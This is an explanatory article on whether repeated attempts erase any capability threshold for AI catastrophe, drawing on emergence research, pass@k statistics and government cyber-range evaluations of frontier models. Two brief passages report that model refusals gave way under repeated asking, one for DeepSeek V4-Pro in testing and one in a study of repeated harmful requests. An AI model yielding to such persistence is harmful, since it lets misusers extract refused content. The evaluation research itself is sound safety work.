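# Repeated attempts and the threshold for AI catastrophe

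## What is the argument that repeated attempts remove the danger threshold?

In AI safety research, a catastrophe is very large-scale harm caused by an AI system, whether acting on its own or used by people, for instance by helping someone release an engineered pathogen or disable critical infrastructure. Much of the planning against such events relies on thresholds. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, AI companies agreed to state which levels of severe risk they would treat as intolerable, and several now publish lists of abilities that would oblige them to add safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares these lists. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, for example, by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writing working attacks on them with no human help.

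A company can draw a line in its policy wherever it likes, but such lines make most sense if weak systems cannot cause a catastrophe, strong enough systems can, and the chance of catastrophe goes from negligible to high over a narrow range of capability. That range is the *danger threshold*, and whether one exists is disputed. One argument against it is that people and AI systems rarely get only one try. If a system fails at something dangerous 999 times in 1,000, somebody who can make 1,000 tries may still get a success, and a slightly better system will only succeed slightly more often. On this view, there is no level of capability at which danger begins.

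### Emergent abilities

The argument comes mostly from a dispute about test scores. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which language models (systems that learn to predict the next word or piece of a word) seemed to acquire a skill all at once. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it could not be predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation. Its score then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The score for Google's LaMDA made the same jump at 68 billion. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) cite starker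 figures from earlier work by Ganguli and colleagues on three-digit addition, where accuracy rose from 1% at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

These models are long out of date, but the shape of the curve became relevant to safety. Wei and colleagues pointed out that risks could emerge in the same way as abilities. If so, tests on today's models might give no warning of what the next one can do.

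Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability q, and the answer counts only if all L tokens are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully right answer is q^L. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is false and use it as an approximation. The illustrative figures below apply this formula to a ten-token answer and do not describe an actual model.

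| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The per-token accuracy in the left column rises steadily. But on a test of 100 such questions, a model at 50% per token would most likely score zero, a model at 70% would get about three right, and a model at 90% about 35. Someone who saw only the test scores would conclude that the skill appeared near the end of that rise.

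Schaeffer and colleagues then tested this account on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They rescored the models' answers by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer. By this measure, performance improved gradually with model size instead of jumping. They also returned to all-or-nothing accuracy but generated many more test questions, because a test with F questions cannot measure a success rate below 1 in F. On the larger test, every model did better than chance, including the small ones that had looked incapable, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as q^L predicts.

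Their survey of published claims also supported this. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced the effect deliberately in a small network that classified handwritten characters. Its accuracy rose steadily, but it seemed to gain the skill abruptly when they counted a success only if it got every character in a sequence right.

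The paper states explicitly that language models may still display emergent abilities, but some of the publicity was less cautious. Based on the paper, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggested that we could perhaps stop worrying about sudden abilities.

### Partial credit, or counting successes

Rescoring the answers and enlarging the test both turned a sudden jump into a gradual rise, but in different ways. Rescoring with token edit distance gives partial credit, which changes what counts as success, while the larger test keeps the same definition of success and measures how often it happens.

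Partial credit is the weaker reply where danger is concerned. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei answered the mirage paper by asking what use partial credit is to someone who wants to know that 15 + 23 is 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but how much credit it deserves is arbitrary, and it is still wrong. Berti and colleagues point out a problem with edit distance in particular. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is one token away from correct but 7,000 away in value. The objection to partial credit is stronger for harmful acts. An intruder who gets through nine stages of a ten-stage break-in and is stuck at the tenth does not control nine-tenths of the network. Such partial progress is not the harm itself, though it may help forecast when an intruder will complete the tenth stage.

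The argument about repeated attempts relies on counting successes, which avoids this objection because it keeps the all-or-nothing outcome that Wei cares about. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. One could track progress by giving partial credit for reaching 90 centimetres, or by counting how often the athlete clears the full hurdle in a thousand attempts. An athlete whose usual jump is a little too low will clear it now and then, and a slightly better athlete will clear it slightly more often.

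However, that count differs from what Schaeffer and colleagues measured, because they pooled many different questions. A success rate of 1 in 1,000 across a pool of sums could mean that the model has a small chance of getting each sum right, or that it always gets one particular sum right and always fails the rest. Trying the same sum again helps only in the first case.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

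In this argument, an *attempt* is one try at a defined outcome, which either succeeds or fails. The *attempt budget*, k, is the number of attempts someone can make before time, money or a response stops them. The *per-attempt success probability*, p, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, treats capability in general as a continuous scale of probability, on which "cannot do it" and "can do it" are labels for ranges whose cut-offs the researcher picks.

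The *expected number of successes* is the average count over the whole budget, and it equals k times p. The *chance of at least one success* takes one more step. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not alter the odds of another, and all have the same p, then the probability that every one of the k attempts fails is (1 − p)^k. Either all of them fail or at least one succeeds, so the chance of at least one success is

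1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a success probability of p = 1 in 1,000 and there are k = 1,000 attempts, the expected number of successes is exactly one. These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate any real risk. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. It is below 100% because the average of one includes cases with multiple successes, which offset cases with none. There are no successes about 37% of the time, exactly one about 37% of the time, and two or more the remaining 26% of the time.

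The expected number of successes is k times p whether or not the attempts are independent, but the chance of at least one success depends heavily on independence. If the thousand attempts always succeeded or failed together, the expected number would still be one, with a 999 in 1,000 chance that none would succeed and a 1 in 1,000 chance that all would.

Risk modellers already use this arithmetic. In the cyberattack model of Anterola and colleagues, an attack succeeds only if every phase succeeds, so they multiply the probabilities of the phases, just as one multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in a ten-token answer. The attacker can first get in through either a deceptive email or a software flaw, so the model calculates the probability of getting in as 1 − (1 − p_phish)(1 − p_vuln), which is the formula above for two attempts with different probabilities.

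### The argument in premises

The case against the danger threshold can now go into four lines.

1. The per-attempt success probability p rises smoothly with capability.
2. Attempts are many and cheap, so k is large.
3. What matters for risk is the expected number of successes, k times p.
4. Therefore risk rises smoothly with capability, and no level of capability marks the start of danger.

The inference is sound for a fixed budget, since k times p is p multiplied by a constant and so has the same shape as p. But "smoothly" has to mean "gradually" here, and a curve with no break can still rise almost entirely within a short stretch. Berti and colleagues make this objection to the mirage paper. The plot of small models' above-chance accuracy has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a climb from under 10% to nearly 100% look like one more even step, and they see no reason to stop calling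 that climb a jump.

The evidence that p rises gradually is better for averages than for single models. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of two sets of published models (1,186 and 4,569), which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, although the largest models did worse on some. But averages can hide jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each of several sizes, varying only the random seed within each size, and tested whether they could add longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned to do it and those that had not, and the clusters remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a continuous measure of error. The gradual change with size was mostly in the share of models that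 succeeded. That share is the probability that a training run produces a successful model, so it doesn't help someone who keeps trying with one finished model from the failing cluster.

The most direct evidence against gradual growth comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study followed small models through training, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes, and recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct next token. This is effectively a per-attempt success probability, with no pass mark that could create an artificial jump. It stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next. In larger models the jump came earlier on average and more reliably. The tasks were simple, such as continuing a repeated sequence, and the models had at most 410 million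 parameters, so the result does not show that p for a long and complicated dangerous act would jump in the same way. Such an act needs many skills, and their separate jumps might average out. But the result does show that gradual growth is an empirical claim, which can fail for a given skill in a given model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not others. For the tasks that matter most, p may also be hard to measure, because it may be far below 1%, where an ordinary test gives a score of zero.

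Anterola and colleagues share the premise about expected successes. They measure misuse by expected harm, which is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. In their model, AI can increase expected harm by raising the number of attempts as well as the chance that each one succeeds. They call their own figures for cyberattacks illustrative. They want to use expected harm to set thresholds, which is consistent with the argument above, because a regulator can choose an amount of expected harm that it will not accept and work back to a level of capability. The argument denies only that such a level exists independently of that choice.

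A rival premise would replace the third line with the claim that one success is enough if it is *irreversible*, meaning that nobody can undo the harm or make corrections afterwards. The risk is then the chance of at least one success. In the example of 1,000 attempts, suppose that p rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The expected number of successes rises from one to ten, so the risk grows tenfold if it is measured by counting successes. Under the rival premise, the chance of disaster rises from 63% to almost 100%, and the other nine expected successes make no difference.

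## Does the chance of success rise smoothly while test scores still read zero?

The first premise of the argument is that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, rises gradually with capability. This is hardest to check for the acts people worry about most. Suppose a laboratory runs a dangerous task 100 times with every new model. If p is one in a million, there is a 99.99% chance that all 100 runs fail. If a later model raises p to one in a thousand, there is still about a 90% chance that all 100 fail. The laboratory will most likely record zero successes for both models, even though p has grown a thousandfold. Yet someone who could make a million attempts would expect one success with the first model and a thousand with the second.

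If p, the chance of success per attempt, is well below 1 in n, a test of n attempts will most likely show zero successes. A score of zero therefore puts only a loose upper limit on p. Measuring how p changes below that limit takes far more attempts.

### Sampling until an answer passes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) did this with small language models. Such models choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. The paper's method, PassUntil, has a model answer one question repeatedly, checks each answer, and stops after the first or second correct one. If the r-th correct answer arrives on try number K, the estimate of p is r/K. Infinite resolution would require unlimited computing power, so in practice the researchers gave up after 10,000 tries on programming problems and 100,000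 on other questions.

All the tries are at one question, unlike in the pooled test by Schaeffer and colleagues, so the result is the kind of per-attempt success probability that matters here.

In a pilot study, Hu and colleagues gave four small published models two BIG-Bench tasks that were very hard for the models: naming a film from a row of emojis and working out dates. They sampled 1, 100 or 10,000 answers per question and counted a question as passed if any answer was right. With enough samples, the models passed most questions.

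Some of those passes meant little, because the scoring rule accepted any output containing the film's title, and a model can produce a title like *It* by accident. Large and small models passed such questions about equally often, so the researchers dropped those questions from the main experiment. A tiny p can therefore come from luck rather than a developing skill, so measuring it once doesn't show that it is rising.

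For the main experiment they trained two series of models with between 0.03 and 2.4 billion parameters, one series on computer code and the other on code mixed with ordinary text. One test was HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems on which an answer passes only if the program passes every check. Two of the problems show how much an average can hide:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Easier problem | Harder problem |
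|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.4% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 35% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.06% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 0.19% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 0.81% |

On the harder problem, p grew thirteenfold between the fourth model and the sixth. If each of the six models had tried that problem once, there would have been about a 99% chance that all six failed.

The paper derives a formula for this growth from an older regularity. A model's *loss* measures how little probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, and loss falls in a predictable way as models of one design get bigger and train on more data. The probability of one correct token is e raised to the power of minus its loss. Multiplying these probabilities over a whole answer, as in the earlier ten-token example, adds up the losses. If the loss on every token falls towards zero at the same rate, the success rate is

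p = exp(−c·N^−α),

where N is the number of parameters, c is larger for harder questions, and α sets the speed of improvement. Under this law −ln p, which is large when success is rare and zero when it is certain, shrinks by the same factor every time N doubles.

Hu and colleagues fitted the law to the six smaller models and forecast the success rate of the 2.4-billion-parameter one.

| Test | Measured | Forecast | Error |
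|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and text | 4.279% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Date questions | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Films from emojis | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The 0.05% highlighted in the abstract is the best of four results and is probably partly luck. The target model was also only about 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for the fit. Where small models solved a problem too rarely to fit a curve, the researchers estimated the success rate from the loss on the correct answer, which assumes that loss and success are related in the same way on hard problems as on easy ones. A simpler fit to the average score on each test was off by 9% to 21%.

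Even so, the last two rows support the premise reasonably well. A model that names the film 0.26% of the time would most likely score zero on one pass through the 41 questions, but its success rate was still within 20% of a forecast made from weaker models.

The same paper also has contrary evidence. It includes eight further tasks in which a model must pick up an odd pattern from four examples, such as rewriting dates in an unfamiliar format. On five of them, performance improved faster than the law predicts, and the rate of improvement rose with model size, which the paper calls accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest one or two models never succeeded in 100,000 tries per question, so the fit meant little.

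Hu and colleagues prove that if the success rate on each step of a chain follows the law, the success rate on the whole chain improves more slowly than the law, so long chains do not explain the acceleration. The early gains come from the easy steps, and the hardest step eventually limits the rate of improvement. They suggest instead that a network contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that one which is useless in small models but improves quickly with size can overtake the others. A curve based on two such mechanisms fitted the data better, but curves with more adjustable parts generally do. Hu and colleagues describe their check of the idea as superficial, and they fitted these five curves after the fact rather than forecasting them. If the idea is right, measurements on weak models could track a mechanism that will soon stop mattering.

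Later studies give the law mixed support. The smooth benchmark averages in Sun and Wang's analysis agree with it. Hu and colleagues could not have detected the kind of split between same-sized models that Zhao and colleagues found, because they had only one series per data mix. Baherwani and colleagues recorded sudden jumps during training, whereas the law compares finished models, so both results can be true. None of these later studies repeated the PassUntil measurements, and the largest model in the original measurements is tiny by current standards.

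### Ten runs at a 32-step attack

For dangerous abilities, the closest thing to a series of p values comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a model starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. The network has no defenders, and nothing happens to a model that sets off an alarm.

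AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get to the end. AISI published further results in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and in July, with its American counterpart, CAISI, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

| Model | Reported | Runs completed | Average steps |
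|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not given |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

By the time of the joint study, the most capable closed models were finishing 6 and 7 runs in 10.

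Ten runs per model are too few to show that p went from zero to 30% to 60% within a few months, as the third column might suggest. If Opus 4.6 really had one chance in ten of finishing, it would still fail ten times in a row 35% of the time. A p of 10% and a p of one in a million could both produce the zero in the table. The rise from three successes to six is no better evidence of a change in p. If nine successes fell at random among the twenty runs of the two Mythos versions, one version would lead by three or more about 37% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 runs, and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. In AISI's first results for GPT-5.5, the model scored 2 in 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

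Wider gaps are better evidence of a real change. By the same calculation, if p had stayed the same, a split as lopsided as none against six would occur only about 1% of the time, so p very probably rose between Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos version. It is impossible to tell from these runs how much p rose, because 60% might be six times the earlier figure or a million times it.

The success rate also depends on how much computing the model is allowed to use. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. In a later post, *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that raising such caps changes both measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. Part of any apparent jump may therefore come from where the tester set the cap.

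Testing models on this network with many repeated attempts, as Hu and colleagues did with film titles, would be expensive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* prices a full Opus 4.6 run at roughly $85, so 10,000 runs would cost about $850,000. DeepSeek V4-Pro runs would cost an estimated $1.19 each, but that model doesn't get as far.

### A small chance or no chance

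More runs would help only if the chance of success on each run, p, were above zero. Someone who guesses at random on a four-digit lock has p = 1 in 10,000 and about a 95% chance of getting in within 30,000 guesses. If the door also needs a metal key that they don't have, p is exactly zero, and the chance of getting in after k guesses, 1 − (1 − 0)^k, is zero for every k. The first hundred failures would look the same in both cases, so they wouldn't show whether p is small or zero.

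A test score of zero can mean that the chance of success, p, is small or that it is exactly zero. A small p can grow gradually, but a p of zero stays there until the missing piece turns up, and may then jump to nearly 1 if everything else is already in place. The argument against the danger threshold therefore requires that p actually be above zero when scores are low, and showing that it could be is not enough.

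A language model rarely has exactly zero chance of producing a given text, because it normally gives every possible next token some probability. But the chance can be too small to matter in practice. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce one particular 100-token answer about once in 10^470 tries. A chance of exactly zero is more plausible when a model has to act in the world, because it may have no way to get a password, machine or piece of information it needs.

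The average number of steps completed can't distinguish these cases either. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, a model with that average would complete the whole chain in roughly one run in five. If every run instead stopped at the same obstacle after step 16, the average would be the same, but the chance of finishing could be zero. AISI had this problem with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), which matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a record doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A missing skill might rule out success on every attempt, while trouble with long plans seems more likely to leave some chance, though it could be negligible if the plan is long enough.

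One way to tell is to give the system information it may lack and run the test again. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems on breaking into web applications and on spreading through simulated company networks, with varying amounts of prior information. The best system, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex software, solved 16.1% of the web tasks with the least information and 33.0% with concrete hints. On the network tasks, its score rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. A lack of information was therefore holding the system back on at least some tasks. The percentages don't show whether its chance of solving those tasks without hints was small or zero, but the systems' results also varied between repeated runs, as one would expect if p was between zero and one for some tasks. Most of the tasks stayed unsolved even with the hints.

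Other failures are a matter of chance. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, compares two OpenAI models on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate on challenges labelled easy rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Both models scored zero on the top level, "Elite", so the newer model may have been much closer to solving one of those challenges, or no closer at all.

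### How fast a smooth curve can climb

Even where p rises smoothly, it can rise quickly. Under the law of Hu and colleagues, this can happen even without accelerated emergence. Each time a model grows enough to halve −ln p, the success rate rises to its square root. The figures below start from one in a million and apply that rule four times. They illustrate the formula and do not describe a real task.

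| Halvings of −ln p | p | Expected successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 3 |
| 3 | 18% | 18 |
| 4 | 42% | 42 |

The left-hand column has no break, and each row follows from the one before by the same rule. But a tester who makes 100 runs for each row would probably see 0, 0, 3, 18 and 42 successes. How long the climb takes depends on how quickly developers achieve each halving, which the formula doesn't cover.

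AI models have been improving quickly at cybersecurity. AISI tracks the length of the tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

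The most striking case came in December 2026. AISI had spent five months building a harder network, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed eleven times in a row only about 4% of the time, so p for these two was probably higher than that. However, a setup error started them further inside the network than AISI had intended, which made the task easier.

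This doesn't refute the first premise, though it looks like the sudden jump that shouldn't happen if the argument is right. GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of success could have been a few per cent, with its predecessors at one in a thousand and one in a million, all on a smooth curve that nobody measured. Its chance could equally have been zero. Irregular's figures for two of the same models show how averaging makes such changes look smaller. Scores on whole groups of challenges rose by a factor of between two and four and a half, while success on a single task, Zero Energy, went from never to always.

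Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI, which built the test, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as now saying there is no evidence the acceleration will slow down.

The evidence that the chance of success rises smoothly is good for averages over many tasks and fair for some simple tasks in small models. There is almost no evidence for any single long and dangerous act, where testers have ten or a dozen runs per model and cannot tell a small chance from none. There is no comparable evidence that the rise is slow. Hu and colleagues could forecast their larger model's performance because they had measured success rates of a fraction of one per cent in the smaller ones. If every earlier model has scored zero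 on a task, a smooth rise gives no more warning than a sudden one.

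## How quickly does success grow with the number of attempts?

A better model raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Someone limited to one model can still make more attempts. If p is 1 in 100 on a single task, 500 independent attempts give a more than 99% chance of at least one success. But researchers usually measure success across a collection of tasks, where it grows much more slowly than in this example.

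### Counting the tasks solved in k attempts

The standard measure is *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single task, it is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports pass@k for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on the 164 HumanEval problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

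One could measure pass@100 by making 100 attempts at each problem and noting whether any passed, but a single yes or no per problem is a noisy result. Chen and colleagues instead made n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the correct ones, c, and took the average over all problems of

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n, so the fraction is the share of all possible batches of k attempts that contain no correct answer. If one of 200 attempts was correct, half of all batches of 100 include it, so the estimate of pass@100 is 50%. Taking p as 1 in 200 and using 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 39%. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler method is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because underestimating p lowers the result by more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it.

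Codex's two scores also show that the problems differed greatly in difficulty. If p had been 28.8% on every problem, the chance of Codex failing any given problem 100 times in a row would have been less than one in a trillion, but about 30% of the problems were still unsolved after 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues give p for three of the problems: 90%, 17% and 0.5%. A hundred attempts would almost certainly solve the first two, but would have only a 39% chance of solving the third.

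The measured p also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. One of the smaller Codex models scored best at a temperature of 0.2 when given one attempt, and at 0.8 when given 100. More random answers are worse on average but more varied, and pass@k measures only whether any of them is right. A tester who picks the temperature that gives the best single-attempt score may therefore underestimate what the model can do in a hundred attempts.

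### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) took this much further in *Large Language Monkeys*. They made 10,000 attempts per problem on four sets of problems: school maths (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH), competitive programming (CodeContests) and maths problems to prove in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs (MiniF2F-MATH). On a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, the model had to fix reported faults in real software. They stopped at 250 attempts per problem on this set because each attempt was a long exchange with software tools.

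The results are history by now, and several of the models were small even in 2024.

| Problems | Model | Attempts per problem | Solved with one attempt | Solved with all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 250 | 15.9% | 56% |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| CodeContests | Pythia, all eight sizes | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

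The 56% on SWE-bench Lite beat 43%, the best single-attempt result of any system at the time. The Pythia-160M result is more surprising, since this tiny model was right less than three times in a thousand and still solved over half the problems at least once. Some of that may be luck, because only the final answer counts on MATH. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning of another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but not of Pythia. They read 105 worked solutions that had led to correct answers in school maths and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them.

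On CodeContests, no Pythia model solved anything. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little computer code in training.

In many of the other cases, every tenfold increase in attempts added roughly the same number of percentage points. Brown and colleagues fitted the results with a curve of the form

pass@k ≈ exp(−a·k^−b),

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the tasks. The fit was good for most combinations and poor for some, most obviously on MiniF2F-MATH. For models from the same family, the curves had about the same shape when drawn against the logarithm of k and were only shifted sideways. Going from, say, 20% to 40% of the problems took each model roughly the same multiple of its earlier number of attempts.

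Success across a set of problems grows slowly with the number of attempts. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts each and 98.44%, or all but two of the 128, with 10,000. A hundred times as many attempts cut the failure rate from 17.1% to about 1.6%, a factor of 11. By contrast, a single problem with a 17.1% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 attempts would have a 0.171^100 chance, or roughly 1 in 10^77, of remaining unsolved after 10,000.

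### Why failures last longer in the average

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where this gap comes from, starting with a single task. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all attempts so far have failed is multiplied by 1 − p each time, so it falls exponentially. The researchers found this pattern on each of the 128 MATH problems in Brown and colleagues' records of attempts by Pythia models.

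When averaged over all the problems, the same records followed a power law, with a failure rate of approximately a·k^−b after k attempts. Strictly, the law describes the negative logarithm of the success rate, which almost equals the failure rate when failures are rare. A power law cuts the failure rate by a fixed factor each time the number of attempts doubles, whereas exponential decay does so with every extra attempt. Under the power law, each further cut therefore takes twice as many extra attempts as the one before.

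This happens because p varies between tasks. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on the first attempt in two hypothetical collections of tasks. In the first collection p is 50% for every task, while in the second it is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The table gives the chance that every attempt at a randomly chosen task fails.

| Attempts | p = 50% for every task | p spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
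|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | about 1 in 10^30 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10^301 | 0.1% |

The right-hand column is 1/(k + 1), so the chance that all ten attempts fail is 1 in 11. Each attempt can be treated as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and succeeding if that number is below p. Since p is also a random number between 0 and 1, all ten attempts fail only if p is the smallest of the eleven numbers, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest.

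Easy tasks are solved almost at once, so the tasks that remain unsolved are mostly hard ones. In the evenly spread collection, the first attempt succeeds half the time, but after ten failures the next attempt succeeds only 1 time in 12. The success rate falls because repeated failure is evidence that a task is hard, not because the tasks change.

How slowly the average falls depends on how many tasks have a p close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b if, near zero, the density of p (how thickly tasks are packed around each value) is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild assumptions the converse holds too, so a power law in the average implies a density of this form. If the density is C·p^(b−1), the failure rate for large k approaches

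C·Γ(b)·k^−b,

where Γ, the gamma function, contributes only a constant.

After k attempts, the tasks still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k. When the density has the required form, the share of tasks with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b. The unsolved share is therefore roughly proportional to (1/k)^b, which is the power law.

For the evenly spread tasks, b is 1, and ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many failures. If b is one half, the same reduction takes a hundred times as many attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct came close to this on MATH, where a hundredfold increase in attempts cut failures by a factor of 11, though two data points are too few to establish a power law.

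The power law can break down in two ways. If every task has a p above some positive minimum, even the hardest tasks are solved after enough attempts, and the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially. If some tasks have a p of exactly zero, the failure rate levels off at those tasks' share of the collection.

The power law thus depends on the collection of tasks as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why it appears in published results: people who build benchmarks deliberately include a range of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to write about a neat pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues also found a similar pattern in how often models eventually comply with repeated requests for content they normally refuse. Dangerous tasks in the real world may not have the same mix of difficulty. The mix also affects how sharp a danger threshold would be, since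 an attacker with many possible targets faces a collection of tasks, while an attacker with a single target does not.

### Forecasting beyond the attempts made

Companies serve hundreds of millions of users, so they have reason to care about k in the millions, but testers can rarely make that many attempts. Chen and colleagues' estimator doesn't help here, since it works only for k up to the number of attempts made.

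An alternative is to fit a power law to the results for small k and extend the line, but *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults in this method. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The tasks may also not follow a power law, or may follow one only at large k. For example, if a collection has many moderately hard tasks and a few extremely hard ones, failures fall quickly at first as the model solves the moderately hard ones, and a line fitted to those early results will predict far too few failures at larger k.

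The paper's own method models the spread of difficulty directly, by assuming that p varies across tasks according to a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two adjustable numbers, α and β. When both equal 1, the spread is even. A smaller α puts more tasks near p = 0, and α is the exponent b of the eventual power law. For a task with a given p, the number of successes in a fixed number of attempts follows the binomial distribution, as with coin tosses. The method chooses the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most likely, then averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted spread for any chosen k.

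Kazdan and colleagues also divide their attempts unevenly, repeatedly returning to the tasks that look hardest, because at large k it matters little whether an easy task has a p of 25% or 75%. They compared forecasts based on as few as one to 100 attempts per task with results from 10,000 attempts on every task. They report that their forecasts matched or beat those of earlier methods in every case they tried. One of those methods, from Schaeffer and Kazdan's power-law paper, put too much weight on very hard tasks.

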